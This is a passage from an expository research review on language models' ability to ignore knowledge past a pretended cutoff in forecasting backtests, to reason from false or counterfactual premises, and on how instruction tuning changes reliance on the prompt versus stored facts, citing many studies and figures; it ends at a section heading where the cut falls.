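Li and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning before forecasting. This made little difference to the scores under the pretended cutoff, but it let the researchers use GPT-4o to check whether the reasoning mentioned anything from after the cutoff. On a sample of 36 texts, GPT-4o's judgments agreed with a human's 94% of the time.

Some leaks were obvious. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited the ratifications by Turkey's and Hungary's parliaments and gave a probability of 100%. But most reasoning showed no visible leak. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at 4%, on the grounds that past wars had rarely ended within a year. Knowledge of the outcome may have influenced the forecast, but a careful forecaster without it might also have said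 4%. A single case like this can't show whether the model used that knowledge, so the comparison of average scores is needed.

Li and colleagues classed three of the nine models as reasoning models. About 98.8% of these models' texts contained no reference to later events, compared with 98.2% for the other six models. Yet the reasoning models had larger gaps, 0.086 compared with 0.064 when the models answered directly, and 0.097 compared with 0.067 when they wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning models were also good at forecasting events they really did not know about, so poor results on the later questions don't explain their larger gaps.

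Li and colleagues blame the training of reasoning models, which rewards tidy reasoning as well as correct answers and may teach a model to argue for an outcome it remembers. The comparison is too rough to show this, because it sets only three models against six, and two of the six are open-weight OpenAI models that were also built to reason. Size could also matter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites evidence that larger models memorise more about the world, so GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may simply have memorised more outcomes that could leak into their answers.

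### Whether the later questions were harder

The gap might have nothing to do with memory if the later questions were harder to predict. Li and colleagues checked this using forecasts that people on Metaculus made in the first two weeks after each question opened. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of only 0.011.

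This answers part of the objection. The people made their forecasts when each question was new, while the models had to pretend that it was January 2023. The earlier questions resolved within about 15 months of that date, and the later ones at least two years after it. Someone forecasting in January 2023 would have found the later questions harder for that reason alone, so even a model that pretended perfectly might show a gap. The 48% figure could therefore understate how well the instruction works.

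A comparison on questions from late 2024 avoids the problem because both models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so it did not include the outcomes, and the model scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2, which had later training data, scored 0.136. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 compared with 0.21 for GPT-5.1, so its better score on the late-2024 questions is hard to attribute to general skill. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own training cutoff rather than at the same date, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

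This is good evidence that DeepSeek used information it had been told to set aside, but it comes from only two models. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek had memorized the outcomes themselves. The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, so its training data may not include some of the last outcomes. More importantly, that data included more about the autumn of 2024 in general, which would help with such questions even if no text stated the answer.

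That second kind of advantage can be large. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Relative to human forecasters, four of the models still did better on the earlier half of these questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score. The models could not have memorised any of the outcomes, so the likely reason is that the earlier questions were closer to the topics in their training data.

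These differences are not much smaller than the gaps of 0.064 and 0.086 that remained under Li and colleagues' instruction. This matters little for judging whether models can pretend that it is January 2023, because they should have ignored background knowledge from 2024 too. But it matters a great deal for estimating how much remembered outcomes inflate a backtest, which can't be done by comparing scores before and after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that such scores alone are compatible with any amount of inflation, from none to the most the scoring scale allows.

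### How a little knowledge goes a long way

Zhang and Stadie also offer a simple model of how a remembered outcome affects a forecast. They treat the forecast as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The weight *w* is 0 if the model uses nothing it remembers and 1 if it simply reports the outcome. The mixture shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w, and the Brier score squares the error, so the score shrinks by (1 − w)². The share of the honest Brier score that memory removes is therefore

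1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Suppose an honest forecaster would give 40% to an event that then happens, for a score of 0.36. A model that gives its memory of the outcome a weight of 0.5 would say 70% and score 0.09. The drop from 0.36 to 0.09 is 75% of the possible improvement, because a perfect score is 0.

This may help explain why instructions to forget work so poorly. As a rough illustration, suppose that a model without the instruction reports remembered outcomes outright, and that the instruction leaves 52% of its advantage in score. The formula then gives memory a weight of about 0.31, so the instruction would have removed more than two-thirds of memory's influence but only about half of the advantage. Real models don't remember every outcome, so the true weight is unknown.

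Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes. Brier scores improved by 0.063 on questions with 64 such documents and did not improve on questions with none. The formula predicted these gains fairly well but overestimated them for the hardest questions. They did not tell either copy to ignore anything, so the experiment shows how memory affects scores, not how well models suppress it.

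### Knowledge that stays out of sight

Models can deny knowing something while the knowledge still affects their answers. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts that set an earlier knowledge cutoff, using three kinds of question. Models changed their answer about 82.5% of the time when the question was directly about a later change, such as who is president, and about 70% of the time when it was about a word that had taken on a new meaning, such as "TikTok". When the later event affected the answer only indirectly, the rate was about 19.2%. For example, a model told to act as if its cutoff were 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after that cutoff.

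A question that asks directly about the hidden fact identifies what the model should leave out. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to recognize that the answer depends on the pandemic. Unlike a false premise such as "Paris is in Italy", an instruction to pretend not to know a fact doesn't supply another to use in its place.

Written reasoning has mixed effects on such questions. In the same study, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed about 72% of its answers to the indirect questions, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3. But Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success on a selection of these questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that reasoning brings up later events. R1 may have done well because a model can often derive the expected answer, in this case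 from the four-year cycle of the Games. Li and colleagues' forecasting questions have no such rule, so reasoning may help less there.

Asai and colleagues raised GPT-4o's success on the indirect questions to 66.4% by having it first restate its pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. In another test, they asked Llama-3.3-70B whether certain historical events had ever happened, with a pretended cutoff up to nine years before each event, so the right answer was always "no". Success rose from 72.0% with the plain instruction to 89.5% with both steps. The wording of the request clearly matters, but even then the model failed about a tenth of the time, though it only had to deny a fact it was asked about.

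More recent models show the same gap between what they say they know and how they answer. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* told GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models to play a person who had never heard of an obscure real product or organisation. In a check of two of the models, with 96 questions each, the persona never claimed to know the item. But on a scale from 1 to 7, the personas rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than invented items with similar names. Psyllium husk, for instance, was paired with the invented "Psyllyer humb". The difference appeared in all five models tested, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41 points.

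For items with a bad record, the average difference was close to zero because two opposite effects offset each other, so it isn't evidence that the model successfully answered as if it didn't know the items. Personas rated real household chemicals and food additives 0.36 points below their invented twins when asked about matters such as safety. They rated real companies and civic organisations with bad records 0.44 points above their twins, perhaps because a familiar name helps even when the record is poor. Some of these differences could come from how the names sound, since a made-up name never matches a real one perfectly. The study also didn't include people who really didn't know the items, so it can't show how far the personas' ratings are from theirs.

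Stating a date can even lead a model to use the knowledge that the date was meant to exclude. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly economic data and asked for predictions, with and without the date. In all six models from 2026, adding the date made predictions for crisis months more pessimistic relative to those for calm years. When Jia attached a false date to the data, the pessimism tended to match the false date rather than the true one. So telling a model that it is September 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis, may itself prompt the model to predict a crisis.

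### Testing forecasters on past events

A good score on past events is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill if the model was only told to forget the outcomes. Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because knowledge of the outcomes leaks into some models' answers more than others'. On the late-2024 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have looked like a much better forecaster than GPT-5.1, although it was slightly worse when neither knew the outcomes.

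Li and colleagues recommend using only questions resolved after the cutoffs of all the models being compared. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* does this, and likewise warns that later facts can leak into a model's answer even when its reasoning doesn't mention them. The drawback of using only such questions is that the newest models have the fewest available.

Zhang and Stadie think older questions can still be useful if researchers have something to compare the scores with. One method is to check whether the Brier score jumps at the model's cutoff. A jump suggests leakage, because background knowledge should fade gradually around that date, whereas remembered outcomes stop there. With this method, they found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff.

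The other method uses a second model that has not seen the outcomes and whose background knowledge fades in a similar way. Subtracting the second model's change in score from the tested model's change gives an estimate of the leakage. Five models that had seemed to leak in a simple before-and-after comparison showed no significant leakage by this method, though it could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. The estimate also depends on the choice of second model, and for one of the five it rose to 0.055 when Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

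Researchers can also try to enforce the cutoff instead of just asking the model to follow it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that checks the date of each claim and keeps only those it can verify are from before the cutoff. *TEMPO* (2026) trains the model to use only information from before the cutoff, which reduced leakage on three prediction tasks from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

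Most of these methods rely on knowing when a model's knowledge ends, and the published date is only approximate. Jia estimated the date from the models' behaviour and found that it could be up to eight months earlier than the developer reported. Questions from after the reported date are still safe to use, but a researcher who looks for a jump at that date may miss it because it happened earlier.

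## Reasoning from a premise the model knows to be false

The question of where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy is in one way easier for a model than an instruction to pretend not to know something, because the question supplies a fact to replace the stored one. The model still has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France while using the stored fact that the tower is in Paris.

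*Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives one reason models might reason poorly from false premises: they train only on facts about the actual world, so they never learn what would follow if a premise changed. That claim is too strong, because training text includes novels, thought experiments and alternate histories. But sentences that place Paris in France must vastly outnumber those that suppose it is somewhere else.

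### If cats were vegetarians

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2022), an early study, used sentences adapted from psychology experiments on how people read about imaginary situations. The examples below come from *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023), a longer version with the same main results.

Researchers gave language models text such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with" and compared the probabilities each model assigned to two possible next words: "cabbages", which fits the premise, and "fish", which fits reality. They tested GPT-3, the smaller GPT-2, and three models that learn by filling in missing words (BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet). The main test used 10,720 computer-generated items.

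GPT-3 preferred the word that fitted the premise in 71.3% of items. It preferred the same word in only 2.5% when the text opened with "Because cats are carnivores" instead. The other models also moved towards "cabbages" after the premise that cats are vegetarians, though less reliably.

A model could prefer "cabbages" without understanding the word "if", because "vegetarians" and "cabbages" often occur near each other and mentioning one makes the other more likely. To test for this, the researchers kept the premise but began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right word. The table shows how often each model preferred "cabbages" or its equivalent.

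| Model | After the vegetarian premise | After the premise and "In reality" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 28.0% |

A model that understood both passages would score high in the middle column and low in the last. Only GPT-3 came close, and it did much worse on the smaller set of items taken from the psychologists' experiments, where its preference for the wrong word fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%. The generated items may have been easier because the misleading word was further from the blank.

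A last experiment replaced "cats" with "the pets" so that models could not rely on stored knowledge of the animals' diet. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so a following sentence about what people in fact feed them should end with "fish". After "Because the pets are vegetarians", it should end with "cabbages". On the generated items, GPT-3 preferred "fish" 47.6% of the time after "if" and 32.2% after "because", so the conditional had some effect. But with no opening sentence, it preferred "fish" 73.8% of the time. The word "vegetarians" pushed GPT-3 towards "cabbages" even in a sentence implying that the pets ate meat. BERT gave the same result after "if" as after "because".

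Most of these models were therefore influenced more by nearby words than by the conditional. This differs from collapse, in which a model gives the answer that would be right without the frame. MPNet's preference for "cabbages" barely depended on whether the text was about the imaginary world or the real one, so the first experiment alone could make the model look fairly good at accepting false premises when it was not.

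The researchers were surprised to find that models overrode a fact more readily when they knew it better. Their explanation, which they did not test, is that facts that appear often in training data probably also appear there in hypotheticals. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, report the opposite tendency. They gave 14 models false statements, in 13 languages, about which countries famous people come from, and models with better factual recall were often worse at following the statements. Both findings can hold, because the 2023 result compares facts within a model, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues compare different models.

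### Mistaking a hypothetical for a fact

A model can also mistake a hypothetical for a report of what happened. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) tested this by asking direct questions about short texts containing hypotheticals. One text says that an invented people called the Zogloxians "would have fought for women's rights" if they had belonged to a progressive society, and the model is asked what the Zogloxians fought for. The text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "None".

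The researchers started with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory. For each question, they wrote one sentence that agreed with the model's knowledge, one that contradicted it, and one about invented people or things, such as the Zogloxians. They rewrote every sentence in five ways: as a negation, with "it is unlikely that", with a verb such as "might have", and as either half of a conditional. None of the rewritten sentences answered the question. They tested GPT-4, LLaMA 2, Mixtral and two versions of GPT-3.5.

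With invented names, all the models did almost perfectly on plain statements, and all but Mixtral handled negation well. Their scores fell sharply on conditionals and on verbs such as "might". When ChatGPT wrongly gave an answer instead of "None", it had nearly always read past the qualifying words: 94.64% of its errors on the invented texts were of this kind, such as replying "women's rights" to the question about the Zogloxians. (The figure is a share of its errors and not of all its replies.)

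The models' stored knowledge made the results harder to interpret. If a hypothetical matched that knowledge, a model was more likely to present it as an answer. If the hypothetical contradicted it, most models replied "None" more often and so scored better. Basmov and colleagues say such models were often right for the wrong reasons, because a contradiction made them decline to answer in general. Contradictions had the same effect in plain statements that did contain the answer. Among the errors on such statements, 93% were refusals and only 7% were answers from memory, such as "the euro" when the text gave the Deutsche Mark as Germany's current currency.

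The models scored higher when told to ignore what they knew and use only the text, and when asked afterwards whether the text supported their answer. Conditionals and statements with "might" were still harder than plain statements and negations.

The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models make these mistakes. The results are still useful for designing tests, because they show that a model can respond to a premise without understanding that it is hypothetical.

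### Four kinds of premise

Yamin and colleagues use the Eiffel Tower question only to illustrate the problem. In their tests, they asked more recent models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, whether one event causes another. In each prompt, they told the model to assume a causal link and then asked a yes/no question, so random guessing would score 50%. They used four kinds of premise.

| How the premise relates to stored knowledge | Premise | Question | Accuracy without fine-tuning |
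|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with it | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% or more |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Eating fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and almost perfect for GPT-5 |

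These results cover GPT-4o answering immediately, GPT-4o writing out its reasoning first, and GPT-5, which is trained to reason before it answers. None did much better than chance when a premise contradicted the model's knowledge, so the difficulty did not come only from having to answer in a single pass.

The models did well only on the two kinds of premise that don't change the answer. Excessive rain damages infrastructure whether or not the prompt mentions flooding, and it leads to flooding whatever fatty food does, so a model could ignore the premise and still be right. The other two kinds do change the answer. For example, nobody would say that rain improves a child's health without a premise connecting rain to the child eating vegetables. Yamin and colleagues regard premises like this one as a milder form of contradiction, since a model presumably has some expectation that rain doesn't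 affect what children eat.

The pattern suggests that the models often ignored the premise, but they can't have done so every time. If every contradictory premise reversed the right answer, a model that always ignored the premise would score 0%. A score near 50% means that the model sometimes followed the premise or was guessing, and yes/no answers don't distinguish the two. Yamin and colleagues describe the replies as switching between the stored fact and the premise in the prompt.

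Some of the errors may also come from the questions. The expected answer about the cactus is yes, because expanding deserts leave more room for cacti. But someone could accept the premise that rain makes deserts expand and still answer no, because too much water rots a cactus's roots. The prompt for immediate answers even invites the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context". Giving the same questions to people would show how many have one obvious answer.

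### What 160 examples taught

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual questions with written explanations. (OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.) Accuracy rose to about 90% on premises that added something new, and it also improved on irrelevant premises. It improved only marginally on premises that contradicted the model's stored knowledge.

In the same experiment, the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, were similar to GPT-4o's, except that fine-tuning made Llama worse when the premise was irrelevant to the question. Fine-tuning may have led it to let any premise influence its answer, relevant or not.

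Fine-tuning might still teach a large model to reason from false premises, since this experiment used only 160 examples. Binder and colleagues used about 30,000 to teach models to predict their own answers. The experiment does show that what a model learns from examples with new information, such as Timmy's vegetables, may not carry over to premises the model believes to be false, even though both kinds of question require it to follow the prompt.

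### Small models with a known set of facts

Nobody knows exactly what GPT-4o read in training or how often. To remove this uncertainty, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented world of entities and relations. Each training example was either a single fact or a conclusion drawn from two facts. Written with familiar names, the structure is:

(Eiffel Tower, city, Paris) and (Paris, country, France) → (Eiffel Tower, city, country, France)

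The training data included every individual fact but only some of the two-step conclusions. Training continued until the models could combine stored facts to work out the missing conclusions, but the data never included a false premise.

The researchers next fine-tuned the models on questions that came with a false premise. The premise changed the first link in the chain in a third of the questions, the second link in another third, and neither link in the rest.

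| What the premise changes | Example | Right answer | Answer from a model that copies the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first link | If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris? | Spanish | Spain |
| The second link | If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | Italy |
| Neither link | If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Canada |

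Early in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. Repeating it gives the right answer whenever the premise changes the second link, so accuracy on those questions rose sharply.

With more training, the models learned to combine a premise with stored facts, as the question about Spanish requires. The paper's text and figure labels are inconsistent about which of the two relevant kinds of question the models got worse at during training. The models never learned to tell when a premise was irrelevant. Their accuracy on questions like the one about New York stayed low, although such questions made up a third of the training examples.

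The fine-tuning questions started from only 20% of the entities, to imitate the narrow range of examples typical of fine-tuning. This may have made the model more likely to copy, because training on a small share of the entities creates less pressure to learn a rule that works for all of them.

Yamin and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning on false premises damaged the models' stored knowledge. To test whether any further training would have done the same, they ran a control with no false premise, in which the models had to write out the intermediate entity before the answer. The models learned this task quickly and reached 100% on test questions, so further training alone does not erase the facts.

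The low scores on irrelevant premises may have another explanation. The models might have retained the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France but answered "Canada" because fine-tuning had taught them to use whatever the premise contained. Asking the fine-tuned models factual questions without a premise would show whether they had forgotten the facts or just not used them.

The models did much better when the researchers mixed the counterfactual questions into the original training. Accuracy approached 100% even on the kind of question they had handled worst. This happened with or without a special marker on the counterfactual examples, though the models learned faster with the marker. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can therefore learn when to apply a premise and when to ignore it, but they struggled to learn this after they had already learned the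 facts. Yamin and colleagues warn that counterfactual examples in early training might harm factual accuracy, but the curves they report for these runs cover only the counterfactual questions.

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, also had success with training on counterfactuals from the start, using numbers in place of facts. Each prompt contained pairs of numbers that followed a rule:

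y = βx + u

Here β is the same for every pair in the prompt, and u is a random amount that differs between pairs. The model was then asked what y would have been in one case if x had been different. Suppose β is 2, and in this case x was 3 and y was 7. Since 2 × 3 is 6, u is 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1, or 11.

As with the Eiffel Tower, the model had to change one thing and keep the rest, using the new x with the same u. No prompt stated β, so the model also had to infer it from the other pairs. A small model built like GPT-2 came close to the lowest possible error, and models did better when their training data were more varied. The experiment shows that transformers can learn to hold the rest of a situation constant. But β changed from prompt to prompt, so the model never had to override anything stored in its weights, which reasoning from a false premise also requires.

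### Why the large models ignored premises

In Yamin and colleagues' study, the small models relied too much on the premise, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 seemed to rely on it too little. The researchers suggest that factuality training explains the difference. Companies train their assistants to give accurate answers and avoid speculation, which rewards agreement with stored facts. A model that has learned to answer that Paris is in France may then do so even when a user asks it to suppose otherwise.

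This is a conjecture. Testing it would require comparing the same large model before and after such training, which they did not do. They do cite evidence that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can weaken its reliance on the prompt.

The comparison between small and large models can't show whether training in factuality makes a large model's facts harder to override, because the models also differ in other ways. The small models had been trained extensively on false premises by the time they began to copy them, whereas GPT-4o was given at most 160 in the experiment. A large model has also been trained on the same facts many times in many wordings, which could make them harder to override even without training in factuality.

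If the conflict with stored facts causes the trouble, having the model deal with that conflict first might help. Joishy and colleagues tried this on logic problems. Some had conclusions that were true in reality, while others had conclusions that followed from the premises but were false, such as one about pigs that fly. The 11 models were told to ignore whether statements were true, but they averaged 72% on problems that agreed with their knowledge and 58% on those that conflicted with it.

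The researchers then asked each model whether the conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed. This cut the gap from 14 percentage points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Answering the question about the real world separately may make a model less likely to confuse it with the question about logic.

The errors were also concentrated in certain forms of argument. The gap was minimal for simple arguments of the form "if A, then B; A; therefore B", and it grew little when the researchers added steps. It exceeded 30 points for two forms that involve negation, including "A or B; not A; therefore B". Models seem able to follow a long chain of false statements if each step is simple. The prompt contained all the premises, so these problems test whether models can set some facts aside, but not whether they can keep using other facts they know.

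### Whether newer models do better

Failures are less common in tests of newer models, but they still occur. The best recent models seldom answer with the stored fact when the prompt supplies a different one, but they still make more mistakes on such prompts than on prompts that match their stored facts.

The clearest evidence is from Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each new version coherent, so events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals. Nine models answered the same questions about both versions.

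Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine models, got 95.7% right on the real texts and 92.3% on the invented ones. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the text, every model did worse on the invented version, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Yet only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these questions repeated the fact from the real article. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 2.0%, and because it made few errors, it repeated the real fact in far less than 1% of all its answers to these questions.

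The drop in accuracy therefore can't come mostly from models falling back on the original answer. Familiar names may make a text easier to reason about. More reasoning did not remove the drop in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with adjustable reasoning effort, where it was significant at every setting.

This test is easier than a false premise in one respect. A text full of invented names is unlikely to trigger a model's stored facts about the Apollo programme, so the stored answer may never compete with the one on the page. Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers, which mixed false statements with familiar ones. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the text became entirely invented. A supposition about Paris resembles the harder, mixed texts because it changes one fact and leaves the rest of the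 world alone. The count of repeated facts covers only the fully invented texts, so the rate for mixed texts could be higher.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) found larger drops in models from 2024 and 2025. Its questions required several linked facts, all of which the prompt supplied. When the researchers rewrote the supporting paragraphs with invented answers at each step, the share of replies that exactly matched the expected answer fell from 59.1% to 50.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 35.0% to 24.8% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A model could sometimes answer the original question from memory but could not recall an invented answer, so part of the drop may not reflect a failure to accept the new facts.

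Questions about surprising facts also provide indirect evidence of improvement. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on the effects of real policies, some of which are counterintuitive. For instance, when daycare centres fined parents for picking up their children late, more parents came late. On the counterintuitive cases where models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, GPT-4.1 was right 43.2% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 94.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 73.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 64.8%.

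GPT-5.2 is evidently much better than GPT-4.1 at giving answers that go against common expectations. But these answers are true and published, so a model can also get them right by remembering the research. How well models did on a study showed no link to how often other researchers had cited it, which is some evidence against pure recall. Asking models to reason step by step helped about twice as much on the obvious cases as on the surprising ones (26.7 versus 13.8 percentage points).

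None of these tests repeats Yamin and colleagues' questions, on which GPT-5 scored near chance when the premise contradicted its knowledge. That result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because a document describing an invented space programme contains all the information the model needs. Given only a one-line premise about rain and deserts, the model has to work out which facts about rain, deserts and cacti still hold.

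Open-ended questions leave even more for the model to work out. On Wang and colleagues' 220 questions, such as what would have happened without smartphones, the six models scored between 52.0 and 64.6 out of 100, with GPT-5.5 the highest. Half of the score depends on how many of an answer's causal links are supported by its text, and half on how well the answer covers what the question requires. The scores therefore don't show how many answers ignored the premise.

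In weak answers, those scoring below 60, all six models more often omitted or failed to support causal steps than departed from the premise. A model might accept, for example, that smartphones had never caught on, but not explain convincingly what would have followed. Causal steps were missing or unsupported in 70.3% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weak answers, while 35.5% departed from the premise. For GPT-5.5, 49.3% of weak answers had missing or unsupported causal steps.

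## How fine-tuning can weaken or strengthen a frame

Fine-tuning may have trained Binder and colleagues' models to ignore the words "if you were asked", and it trained Yamin and colleagues' small models to repeat whatever a false premise named. These are opposite faults, but both could occur because a model learns to use a frame only as far as its training examples require.

### What the examples have to contain

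Each fine-tuning example has a prompt and a target reply, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that reply more likely. The table shows an invented training set of four examples about the capital of Peru, which is Lima.

| Prompt | Target reply | Reply of a model that reads only the direct question |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | Lima | Lima |
| If you were asked for the capital of Peru, what would you say? | Lima | Lima |
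| I think it's Cusco, but what is the capital of Peru? | Lima | Lima |
| Suppose Peru had moved its capital to Cusco. What would its capital be? | Cusco | Lima |

A model that ignores the frame and answers only the direct question gives the target reply on each of the first three examples, so training on them doesn't favour a model that reads the frame. Ignoring the frame is also the simpler rule. Only the fourth example penalises a model for doing so, and a few examples like it may not be enough. If 3 examples in a set of 100 were like the fourth and the rest were like the first three, a model that ignored every frame would still be right 97% of the time.

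Neutral examples don't always do harm. If a model already answers "Lima" to the second prompt with near certainty, training on that prompt changes almost nothing, and the model should remain able to use other frames. The third prompt is riskier because a model that tends to agree with users will sometimes answer "Cusco", so training has to reduce the influence of the user's words. It is hard to predict from the examples alone how far that reduction will spread to other words.

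### Reliance on the prompt rises and then falls

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, and it should make models pay more attention to what a user writes. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that it does so only at first. They tested models repeatedly during training with prompts that contradicted the models' stored knowledge. Some prompts contained passages about fictional world events or biographies with altered details. Others asked for a new ending to a famous saying, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

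As Llama 2 7B trained on TULU, a general instruction dataset, its rate of following the prompt rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. On the passages about world events, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Meanwhile, the model's scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred in Mistral and Pythia models and with two other training datasets. The peak often came well before a model had seen all the training examples once, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the drop. Telling the models to put the prompt ahead of their own knowledge didn't prevent it.

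The researchers used the Alpaca dataset to look for the cause. They first removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals, in case training had strengthened the model's memory of those facts. The model's reliance on altered passages about capitals still fell. Next, they kept only the examples that came with a supporting text, about 30% of the dataset, and it fell again. But when they removed the quarter of examples whose target replies were easiest to predict without the text, the model's reliance on the altered passages barely fell.

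In those examples, the text repeats what the model already knows. Suppose a user supplies an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asks which country he plays for. The model can answer from the overview or from memory, and training rewards the right answer either way. If the user instead supplies a table of scores and asks for the best five players, the model has to use the table to get the right answer.

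To see why reliance on the prompt first rises, consider how training measures error:

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the target reply)

In an invented example, a model first gives the target a probability of 0.1 on the score table and 0.6 on the Messi question, so the losses are 2.3 and 0.5. The score table therefore has more influence on training, and the model learns to use the prompt. Later the probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.7, and the losses fall to 0.1 and 0.4. The Messi question now has more influence, and the model can reduce its loss there by relying more on memory.

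Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal happens in a single-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. They also found that Llama's average attention to the supplied text rose and then fell, but they don't claim that this explains the behaviour of a large network.

Their result suggests a remedy: adding examples in which the prompt contradicts stored knowledge. The researchers added such examples to Alpaca, equal to 10% of the dataset. The model became better at following altered biographies, which resembled the new examples, but no better at giving famous sayings a new ending. Its accuracy on an ordinary reading test also fell from 76% to 62%. Like the 160 examples that Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the added ones seem to have taught a habit for one kind of prompt rather than a general tendency to follow premises.

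Other training data can have the opposite effect. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that models trained with supporting text rely more on the text they receive and less on stored knowledge. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that training Qwen3 models with more supporting text made them more accurate when a test supplied helpful text, but generally less accurate when the text was missing or misleading. These findings are consistent with those of Goyal and colleagues if the supporting texts contained information that the models lacked. Examples whose answers depend on information in the prompt may be scarce in ordinary instruction data, since *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found few of them in three such datasets.

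### One sentence or a whole passage

The models in Goyal and colleagues' study are old, but a comparison of newer ones also found that instruction tuning reduces the influence of the prompt. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models before and after instruction tuning. The prompts contained a false claim, either in one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a short passage that also mentioned his NBA career. The table shows how often each model then gave the false answer.

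| Model | One sentence, before tuning | One sentence, after tuning | Passage, before tuning | Passage, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models had become less likely to set aside what they knew when given only one sentence. They could still do it, since they nearly always did after reading a passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) likewise found that four of five models followed a single conflicting source at least 94% of the time.

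It is sensible for an assistant to reject a false statement that comes with no support. But a hypothetical premise is usually also a single unsupported sentence, so a model that has learned to distrust such sentences might reject "suppose Messi played basketball", although the user isn't claiming that he does. Pandere and colleagues tested only flat assertions, so their results don't show whether the tuned models can tell a supposition from a false claim.

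### Training a model to disregard a cue

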